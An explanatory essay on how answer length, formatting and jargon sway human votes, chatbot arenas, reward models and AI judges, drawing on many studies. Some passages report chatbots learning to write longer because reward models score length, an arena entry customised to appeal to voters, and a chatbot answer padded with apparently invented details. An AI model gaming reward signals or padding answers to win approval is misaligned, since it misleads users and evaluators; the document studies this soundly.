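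The difference in strength between two chatbots is measured in log-odds. If chatbot A wins 60% of its votes against chatbot B, its odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so A's strength is 0.405 above B's. If B also beats C 60% of the time, A is 0.81 above C and should win 69% of their votes, even if voters have never compared the two. Real votes aren't this consistent, so the arena uses the strengths that best fit all of them.

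To adjust for length, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds a term to this prediction:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + c × (difference in length)

The coefficient c is the same for all models, and the arena estimates it and the models' strengths together from the votes. As an invented example, suppose again that A beats B 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.405, but that A's answers are longer and the length term is 0.30. That leaves 0.105 for the difference in strength, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53%, so A still ranks above B but by much less.

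LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. Twenty extra words give 0.02 when the shorter answer has 500 words and 0.33 when it has 20. This makes sense if readers notice when one answer is twice as long as the other but not when it is 4% longer.

### The size of the coefficient

LMSYS also adjusted for formatting by counting the lists, headers and bold phrases in each answer. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* also adjusted for emojis and tone. The coefficients in the table are comparable because LMArena rescaled each feature first.

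| What the arena adjusted for | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only (2024) | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only (2024) | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length and formatting (2024) | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length, formatting, emojis and tone (2025) | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

Length has by far the largest coefficient, 0.238. If length differences are measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of votes between equally strong models. Formatting looks much more important when the arena leaves length out, presumably because answers with many lists also tend to be long.

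Adjusting for length and formatting moved some models far up or down the ranking. Grok-2-mini fell from joint sixth to 15th with the length adjustment, and to 18th with both adjustments. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th with the length adjustment alone, but to 8th with the formatting adjustment alone. So a small coefficient can still matter for a model whose answers look very different from its rivals'.

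The 2025 coefficient predates today's top-ranked models. A more recent estimate comes from compar:IA, an arena run by the French Ministry of Culture. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed about 80,000 of its votes, cast between February 2025 and May 2026, in *Worth the Wait?*. They compared votes between the same two models in the same month and found that an answer's chance of winning was 13.9 percentage points higher if it was about 2.7 times as long as its rival. At that rate, doubling the length adds nearly 10 points. LMSYS uses a different scale, so we can't tell from these figures whether French voters care more or less about length than Chatbot Arena visitors do.

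### Why a positive coefficient doesn't prove bias

Suppose a visitor asks how to keep bread fresh. One model says in ten words to put it in a bag. The other takes eighty words to recommend freezing it in slices and explain that bread goes stale faster in a fridge. If the visitor votes for the second answer because its advice is better, the regression records only that the longer answer won. Enough votes like this would produce a positive coefficient for length even if every voter judged perfectly and nobody cared about length.

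The adjustment would then take away credit that the second model earned by being useful. LMSYS acknowledges the problem, giving the example that a model's answer can be both longer and better when it writes out its reasoning. It calls its analysis observational and says it hopes to run randomised trials.

The error can also go the other way. If the longer answers were worse on average, voters who knew the subject would vote against them, and this could hide a preference for length among voters who didn't. The coefficient would then be close to zero even though some votes were inflated.

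The way the regression estimates c has a less obvious problem. The regression also gives each model its own strength, so if a model always wrote answers twice as long as everyone else's, the regression couldn't separate the effect of length from the model's quality. It has to rely on variation, such as votes where a model wrote more than it usually does. But a model may write more on a question because it has more information to give, or because the question needs a longer answer. The arena then uses c to correct for the habits of models that are long-winded on everything.

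Using one length coefficient for all prompts is also a crude correction. Extra words in an answer about the capital of France are probably padding, but in an answer about why rents have risen they may describe another cause. The adjusted ranking is still useful despite both objections. If a model drops a long way after the adjustment, its original position depended on something associated with length, and someone has to read the answers to find out what.

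### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a high Chatbot Arena score for one of them, Maverick. The score belonged to an experimental chat version that Meta had not made available for download. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to appeal to human voters. The public version ranked far lower when the arena added it.

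The experimental version was known for long, chatty answers. According to LMArena, it and Grok-3 dropped in rank after the adjustment for length, formatting, emojis and tone, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Its emojis seem not to have helped, since the coefficient for emojis was –0.004. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029, about an eighth of the one for length.

Length, detail and tone tend to come together. One of LMArena's examples of a very positive answer responds to the question of which actor had a Doberman called Kirk. The chatbot named James Dean, spent well over 200 words describing how the dog rode in his Porsche and outlived him, and listed biographies as sources. The more obvious candidate is William Shatner, who played Captain Kirk in *Star Trek*, so the details may well be invented. To a voter who didn't know this, the answer would look thorough, friendly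 and well sourced.

The dispute was about disclosure, and it doesn't show how much of the experimental version's score came from length. Meta had changed more than one thing, and nobody published a version that differed from the public model only in the length of its answers. The ranking LMArena released with its open-source code, *Arena-Rank*, still lists the experimental version at 1,067 points, compared with 1,124 for the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the scale arenas normally use, that gap means the experimental version would win about 42% of votes between the two.

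Soon afterwards, researchers criticised the arena for letting some companies test models privately and publish only selected scores. In its reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena thanked them for the feedback and said it planned improvements. With private testing, a company could enter several versions that differ mainly in length and tone, and release whichever one voters liked best. The company could also gain from luck, because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high.

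Arenas now differ in what they adjust for. Scale AI, which supplies training data, started its own arena in 2025, and the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that adjusts for response length, formatting and loading time.

### The same text, streamed or shown at once

Loading time matters because voters also see an answer arrive. Chatbots normally *stream* an answer, showing the text as the model writes it. The designers of compar:IA expected faster answers to have an advantage, if anything. Chen and colleagues found the opposite for answers that appeared all at once.

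The study relies on a cost-saving measure that the site introduced in March 2026. When a visitor typed a prompt that a model had already answered, the site randomly chose whether to generate a fresh answer or replay a stored one. The site was meant to replay stored text gradually, but a fault shortened the pauses. The median replay took 0.3 seconds to appear, compared with 4.3 seconds for the median fresh answer.

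Replayed answers won 22% of their 474 decisive (non-tied) votes against fresh answers. Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt and estimate that being replayed lowered an answer's chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points.

They also found 265 stored texts that had received decisive votes in both forms. On average, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when streamed and 29% when shown at once. The site hadn't assigned all of these texts to the two forms at random, so this comparison is less reliable than the lottery, but it rules out that the replayed answers were just worse texts.

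Voters could add labels to explain their choice, such as "complete" or "superficial". When the same answer was replayed word for word, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. So when voters say that a longer answer won because it was more complete, that is not good evidence that they compared the contents.

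Chen and colleagues suggest that people may give credit for work they can see, or may find text easier to read as it unfolds and skim a block that appears all at once. The votes don't distinguish between these explanations. Part of the penalty comes from the contrast with an answer still being written next to the replay. But visitors could also give individual answers a thumbs-up, and replays got fewer of these even when both answers on the screen were replays.

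If length wins votes, it is probably because of the text itself rather than the time it takes to appear. Long answers take longer to write out, so people might prefer them because they credit visible work, but the study gives some evidence against this. Among streamed answers, those that took longer than usual for their length were no more likely to win. The best estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points from doubling the wait, while doubling the length goes with a gain of nearly 10 points.

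The lottery covered only repeated prompts, and the ten most common made up 62% of the answers that could have been replayed. Many of these prompts were short questions that pupils or students had typed identically. The effect could be smaller for someone who asks a question that matters to them and reads both answers carefully.

### How reward models learn to like length

Votes also influence how chatbots write, because developers train reward models on people's choices between answers. They usually use the same formula as the arenas, in which the log-odds of people preferring one answer to another equal the difference between the answers' scores, but without a separate term for length. If people choose the longer answer in 60 out of 100 pairs, a model that only counts words will predict 60 of the choices correctly, so training will push the reward model to score longer answers higher unless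 other features predict the choices better.

The developers then train a chatbot to write answers that get high scores. Writing more is easier than being right more often, so the chatbot may learn to write longer answers. It can end up doing this in nearly every conversation, even if length changes only some votes.

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) review earlier studies that found reward models use length as a shortcut for judging quality, and measure how much longer chatbots' answers are than necessary. They gave 76 models 304 prompts that need only a very short answer, such as a question about the capital of Australia. The median excess length varied about tenfold between models.

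Such a large range suggests that long-windedness depends on choices in training, but the study doesn't show that reward models caused it. Another possible cause is uncertainty. Borisov and colleagues cite research in which models wrote more when they were uncertain, and in which the wordier answers were often less accurate.

*One Bias After Another*, published in March 2026, tests the reward models directly. The researchers had a small language model solve school arithmetic problems 100 times each. For each problem, they picked one right solution, averaging 171 words, and one wrong solution, averaging 184. They then had the model expand the right solution to about 477 words without changing the answer. A reward model that scores only correctness should prefer the right solution to the wrong one equally often, whether the right solution is the original or the expanded version.

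Length affected the judgments of all five reward models. The oldest, based on a language model called DeBERTa, usually preferred the right solution when it was long but did no better than chance when it was short. It apparently relied on length and had little ability to identify the correct solution. Several newer models were less likely to prefer the right solution when it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

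The researchers didn't lengthen the wrong solutions, so the experiment didn't directly measure how often a long wrong answer beats a short right one. It also used only arithmetic, where any words beyond the working are unnecessary. On a broader set of prompts, one of the newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still tended to give longer answers higher scores (a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model). That may be reasonable, since longer answers to open questions can be better.

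They also tried to reduce the effect of length by finding the direction in each reward model's internal numbers that distinguished long right solutions from short ones, and removing it. For the DeBERTa model, this cut the correlation between length and score on the broader prompts from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across all five models on a standard test fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

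### People and AI judges

Developers often replace human voters with a language model, which compares two answers for a fraction of the price. If the model picks the longer answer more often than people do, a chatbot it ranks highly may disappoint users.

AlpacaEval, an early example, used GPT-4 Turbo to compare answers to 805 instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) explains that the original version did not correct for length because people had shown similar biases on the data. This became harder to defend once the test was a public leaderboard, since developers could raise a model's score by making it write more. According to Borisov and colleagues, removing the effect of length brought the scores closer to Chatbot Arena's rankings. Those rankings came from unadjusted human votes, so the AI judge had probably been giving length more weight than people did.

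A newer and much larger comparison, *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), uses 1.3 million human choices between long answers to questions. The choices come from Chatbot Arena, votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, and an earlier research dataset. Three AI judges also chose between the answers in a sample, and each agreed with people about 68% or 69% of the time.

| AI judge | Chose the longer answer, people the shorter | Chose the shorter answer, people the longer | Share of disagreements where the judge chose the longer |
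|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 248 | 171 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 248 | 184 | 57% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 232 | 199 | 54% |

The imbalance is unlikely to be chance for GPT-4o and Gemini, but it could be for Llama 4. These counts don't prove that the judges overrate length, though. If people chose the shorter answer in 59% of all the pairs, a judge that made its mistakes at random would produce GPT-4o's figure. Interpreting the table requires knowing how often people chose the shorter answer overall.

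Jahan and colleagues also looked at which qualities predicted people's choices. Coherence and completeness had the largest weights (0.59 and 0.41), and conciseness had a smaller positive one (0.17). People in this dataset seem to have wanted answers that covered the question without wasting words, a preference that would be hard to detect from length alone. The conciseness measure is rough, though, because it depends on the proportion of words that carry content.

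In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested AI judges on pairs of answers that differed only in padding. A language model expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding new facts, so an unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. The share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, –0.04 for GPT-4o and –0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

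With 50 pairs, Claude's figure means only that it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one. The padding also came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the Gemini judges may have favoured the style of their own model family. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, and each of the five judges chose the full answer at least 88% of the time. Even the judges that did not favour padded answers usually chose the longer answer when it had more content.

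GPT-4o was neutral about padding in this experiment but leaned towards longer answers in the data that Jahan and colleagues collected, possibly because those answers contained extra material that made GPT-4o, but not people, more likely to choose them. The difference may also be due to the missing figure for how often people chose the shorter answer.

Soumik compared the judges with people on formatting but not on padding, so the experiment can't show whether Llama and Gemini prefer padded answers more strongly than human readers do. In the formatting comparison, two people saw 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings and lists. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of the five judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time.

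## When length, detail and technical language are evidence of quality

A voter who picks the longer of two chatbot answers may be following a rule that works well elsewhere. Suppose two neighbours advise someone whose boiler keeps losing pressure. One says there is probably a leak. The other describes the expansion vessel, explains how its air charge runs down, and says where to find the valve. A householder who knows nothing about boilers would sensibly trust the second neighbour more.

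The householder can't check either diagnosis, but a long, detailed, technical one is evidence that the speaker understands boilers and is therefore more likely to be right about them. Someone who understands boilers can say more about them and name their parts, and anyone else would struggle to invent such an account.

A cue can be useful even to readers who have some ability to check an answer, as long as it tells them something they can't easily find out another way. On Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for one-off jobs such as website design, employers had little other evidence of a worker's ability. Galdin and Silbert (2025) estimate in *Making Talk Cheap* that workers' visible characteristics, such as their reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Readers who can judge the content have less need of cues. Among the students who read arguments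 against preserving the environment, length barely affected those with the most relevant knowledge.

### What length is worth, in numbers

The strength of a cue depends on how much more often it appears in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose people write 200 answers, half of them right, and that 60% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones are long. That makes 60 long right answers and 30 long wrong ones, so a long answer is right 60 times out of 90, or 67% of the time, compared with 50% for all the answers.

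In general, by Bayes' rule:

P(right | long) = P(long | right) × P(right) ÷ [P(long | right) × P(right) + P(long | wrong) × P(wrong)]

The table applies this to three invented sources that are each right half the time.

| Source | Right answers that are long | Wrong answers that are long | Chance a long answer is right | Chance a short answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
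| Chatbot that nearly always writes at length | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Chatbot that writes at length slightly more often when wrong | 80% | 90% | 47% | 67% |

A long answer from the first chatbot gives the reader no information about its quality, however thorough it looks. Readers who trust the other chatbot's answers more when they are long are making a small mistake. Its short answers are more informative, but only 15% of its answers are short.

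A reader who learned the rule from people's answers and applies it to either chatbot will be overconfident. Readers often don't know who wrote a text. If half the answers on a website come from people and half from the first chatbot, 75% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones are long. A long answer is then right only 56% of the time, so readers who trust long answers at that rate will trust those written by people too little.

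### Detail and length in what people write

Research on lying has measured how detail relates to honesty. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) had four interviewers question 23 people who were telling the truth and 21 who were lying. Each interviewee would earn a reward if the interviewer believed them. The interviewers scored the detail in each account from 0 to 10 and believed any account that scored 6 or more.

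Of the true accounts, 91% scored at least 6, compared with 33% of the lies. If half of all accounts are true, a detailed account is true about 73% of the time and a less detailed one about 12%. These figures are stronger than the invented 60% and 30%, but they come from only 44 interviews. They also concern lies rather than mistakes, and a neighbour who sincerely but wrongly blames the expansion vessel can describe it in as much detail as one who is right.

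People don't necessarily make good use of detail as a cue by themselves. In two larger studies, with 338 participants in total, Verschuere and colleagues asked some people to judge whether written statements were deceptive, using any cues they liked, and asked others to rate only how detailed the statements were. The first group judged 50% to 52% of the statements correctly, no better than guessing. The second group's ratings of detail classified 65% to 67% correctly.

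Question-and-answer websites provide much more data on length, but they mostly record which answer the asker accepted. On Stack Overflow, the accepted answer was the longest 63% of the time, according to *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026). Accepted answers averaged 1,160 characters and the others 754. How far 63% exceeds chance depends on how many answers each question had. With two answers, the longest would be accepted half the time by chance, and with three, a third of the time.

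An asker on Stack Overflow can often run the suggested code, so acceptance is some evidence that an answer works. But the study notes that a question often has several good answers, in which case the choice may be a matter of taste. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) criticises earlier research for treating the accepted answer as the best one without correcting for askers' biases. If askers themselves use length as a cue, the 63% partly reflects the length bias it might seem to justify.

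Other studies of these sites disagree about length. *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* (2021) reviews some studies in which length was the main sign of a good answer, and others in which length was unrelated to which answer was best and the writer's reputation predicted quality better. *Leveraging Textual Features for Best Answer Prediction in Community-based Question Answering* (2015) found that accepted answers on Stack Overflow were longer and used longer and less common words. But when a program used such features to identify accepted answers, only 58% of the answers it picked were correct.

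A similar pattern appears in medical answers written by people. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, longer answers received higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.36), mainly because the specialists' longer answers scored higher than their shorter ones. Likewise, in the study of patient messages, length was clearly associated with satisfaction only for the clinicians' replies.

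The retina specialists' median answer was 47 words long, while the four chatbots' medians ranged from 97.5 to 239.5. Even if a specialist's longer answers are better than the same specialist's shorter ones, a reader can't infer that a chatbot's 200-word answer reflects more knowledge than a specialist's 47-word answer, because the specialist may just have had less time.

### Why cost makes a cue informative

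In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described how an action can reveal ability if it is easier for able people than for others. Suppose a job on Freelancer.com would earn a worker $100, and tailoring the application to the job raises the chance of getting it by 20 percentage points. The tailored application is then worth $20 to the worker. An able programmer sees what the job requires and can write it with $10 worth of effort. A weaker programmer would need $30 worth of effort, and so sends a generic application. Employers can then tell the two apart, even though the weaker programmer could also have written a tailored application.

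If a tool makes tailoring almost effortless for both programmers, both send a tailored application, and tailoring no longer shows who is able. The numbers in this example are invented, but Galdin and Silbert found much the same thing on the site. They used a language model to score how well each application addressed the job, and click data to measure how long the worker spent on it.

Before language models became common, employers valued tailored applications. One standard deviation more tailoring raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, which predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully.

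In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that wrote applications. Among applications written with it, the more tailored ones tended to involve less effort. After language models became widespread, tailoring no longer predicted whether the people hired would complete the job, and employers were willing to pay much less for it.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated the market as it was before language models, but without the signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures depend on the assumptions of their economic model, including that more able workers find it easier to write good applications, but the fall in how well tailoring predicted outcomes comes directly from the data.

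Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site when it gave some workers a tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks then fell by 52%. The fall was immediate, and larger among experienced employers, who turned to workers' job histories instead. People can therefore stop relying on a cue fairly quickly, at least if they hire often and see how the work turns out, but someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine may never learn whether the answer was right.

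Neither study measured length or the correctness of an answer, but a tailored application resembles a detailed answer because both take knowledge and effort to write unaided.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured how complex the writing was in preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Their main measure rises with sentence and word length. Among preprints written without language models, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed venue by June 2024. The opposite was true of preprints apparently written with a model's help.

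Reviewer scores at a large machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Kusumegi and colleagues argue that polished prose becomes weaker evidence of the author's command of the subject as it takes less effort to produce.

But complex prose may have impressed peer reviewers before, and signs of machine writing may have put them off since, whatever the quality of the research. Kusumegi and colleagues also identified machine-assisted papers by statistical word patterns in the abstracts, a method that can miss heavily edited text, and they don't claim to have shown cause and effect. Still, their results fit those from Freelancer.com.

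*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) lists three qualities that make a signal credible: being hard to fake, being verifiable by others, and requiring the sender to give something up. The paper argues that generative AI may undermine all three for written messages, partly because readers usually can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Readers have less need to know who wrote a specific claim, such as a figure for Brazil's population, because they can look it up as easily as ever. Detail therefore keeps some of its value for readers who are willing to check it, but length and polish give them nothing to check.

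### Length and correctness in language models

Even when an answer takes no effort to lengthen, its length can be evidence about its correctness if the two are connected in some way. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) found that all four models it analysed were less certain when their answers were longer. A reader who knew this could treat a long answer from a model as a mild warning, which is the reverse of the rule for answers written by people.

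Most recent measurements come from reasoning models and are in *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a model produces. Much of this text is reasoning that users may not see in full. The table shows the average lengths of right and wrong responses.

| Model | Questions | Length when right | Length when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reasoning models | Mathematics | under 3,000 tokens | over 6,000 tokens |
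| DeepSeek R1 | Medicine | 3,648 characters | 8,118 characters |
| GPT-5 | Difficult questions in Korean | 8,807 tokens | 5,532 tokens |
| Qwen3-32B | Difficult questions in Korean | 10,931 tokens | 6,570 tokens |

The mathematics figures are from *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), in which wrong responses were longer than correct ones in all four combinations of model and question set. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports the same tendency in nearly every model tested. The pattern held well below the maximum length, so running out of space doesn't fully explain it.

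Difficulty could explain these results, because hard problems take longer to work through and are easier to get wrong. To control for difficulty, *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) collected 100 responses to each question from each reasoning model and 256 from each ordinary one, then compared right and wrong responses to the same question. The reasoning models' shorter responses were still more likely to be right. For ordinary models, length had no stable relation to correctness, as with the chatbot in the invented example, which writes at length whether it is right or wrong.

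Longer working can also be a sign of a correct answer. On the Korean questions in *KAIO* (2025), GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B wrote more when they were right, and most of the other models showed no detectable difference. A reader who had learned from one model to distrust long working would be misled by another.

Bayes' rule needs the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that are long, not their average lengths. *Medical reasoning in LLMs* gives enough information for a rough estimate of these shares for DeepSeek R1. The model answered 93 questions correctly and 7 incorrectly, and the paper suggests 5,000 characters of reasoning as a practical threshold for trusting an answer. If lengths followed a bell curve with the published averages and spreads, about 26% of right answers and 77% of wrong ones would have longer reasoning than that.

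If an answer otherwise had a 50% chance of being right, reasoning that long would lower the chance to about 25%. But DeepSeek R1 answered 93% of these questions correctly, and from that starting point the chance falls only to about 82%. Long reasoning would be a good reason to double-check an answer, but most answers with reasoning that long would still be right. The estimate is based on only seven wrong answers, so it could easily be far off.

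Users mostly judge the visible answer, and the evidence there is weaker. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions* compared ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude's answers about recovery from back surgery, which averaged 294, 445 and 462 words. Length was essentially uncorrelated with experts' accuracy ratings (0.02). Longer answers were rated slightly lower for quality (–0.24) and even for completeness (–0.22).

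The negative correlations combine answers from three chatbots, so they may partly reflect differences between the chatbots. Within each chatbot, the correlations between length and quality were –0.22, 0.19 and –0.43, and only the last, for Claude, was statistically significant. For accuracy, at least, these answers resemble those of the invented chatbot whose answer length is not evidence of quality.

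A chatbot's details can also become less reliable when it is asked for a longer answer. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, in about 100 to 500 words. They split each text into single facts and checked them automatically against Wikipedia and Google results. In the biographies, 94.5% of the facts were correct at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. In the other descriptions, the share fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

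If a 100-word biography contains 15 facts and a 500-word one contains 75, the short one has about 14 true facts and 1 false one, while the long one has about 68 true facts and 7 false ones. The long one has nearly five times as many true facts, but the number of errors grows by an even larger factor. The conjunction rule makes a longer answer less likely to be entirely true, and here each fact was also less reliable on average.

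Zhao and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the decline in accuracy. To see whether early mistakes lead to later ones, they changed a fact in the opening sentence, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue. The rest of the biography was about as accurate as before (91.2% against 90.8%). Having more text to build on didn't reduce accuracy either. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it covered several, which suggests that it uses its most reliable facts first and less certain ones later.

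Obscure facts may also be harder for an automatic checker to confirm, which could exaggerate the decline. The checker agreed with human judges 89% of the time, so its errors are not small compared with a four-point fall. The experiment also used only one model, and newer models may have more reliable facts to draw on. Still, it shows that added detail is most suspect in long answers about narrow subjects that few people have written about.

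### Jargon as a pointer to other people's knowledge

Technical terms were easy to copy long before chatbots. An author who has heard of base excision repair can mention it without understanding it, so the argument that hard-to-fake features are evidence of quality supports jargon less than it supports a detailed account. Cruz and Lombrozo defend jargon on grounds that don't require the author to understand it.

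Nobody can understand every science, so people depend on others who each know part of it. On this view, a reader who meets an unfamiliar term can treat it as a placeholder for knowledge that specialists have. The term also gives the reader something to look up and a clue about whom to ask. Cruz and Lombrozo add that readers may reasonably infer from the term that the phenomenon has an underlying cause, fits into a larger theory or is complicated. Jargon can therefore make a circular explanation informative, even to readers who don't understand the words.

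Cruz and Lombrozo also defend the deference to experts that jargon encourages, arguing that lay readers are usually poorly equipped to judge whether a scientific claim is true.

The main objection to treating technical language as evidence of quality is that invented words also made circular explanations more satisfying, although no specialist uses these words and looking them up would turn up nothing. Readers could hardly have known this, and most technical-looking words outside an experiment are real, so it may have been reasonable for them to take the words as a sign of quality. But they still couldn't use the words to tell whether an explanation drew on real knowledge.

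Real technical terms have a similar weakness, since they make even the author of a circular explanation seem more expert. Even when a term shows that specialists understand the subject, it doesn't show that the answer uses their knowledge correctly.

Deference and satisfaction also have opposite effects on whether a reader seeks more information. A reader who takes "base excision repair" as a reason to ask a doctor about scented candles benefits from the term, but one who takes it as the missing part of the explanation has no reason to ask anyone. Cruz and Lombrozo worry that chatbots' jargon may encourage people to stop looking for information too early. They also suggest that models may learn to include jargon by default if it appeals to readers. They didn't test either possibility.
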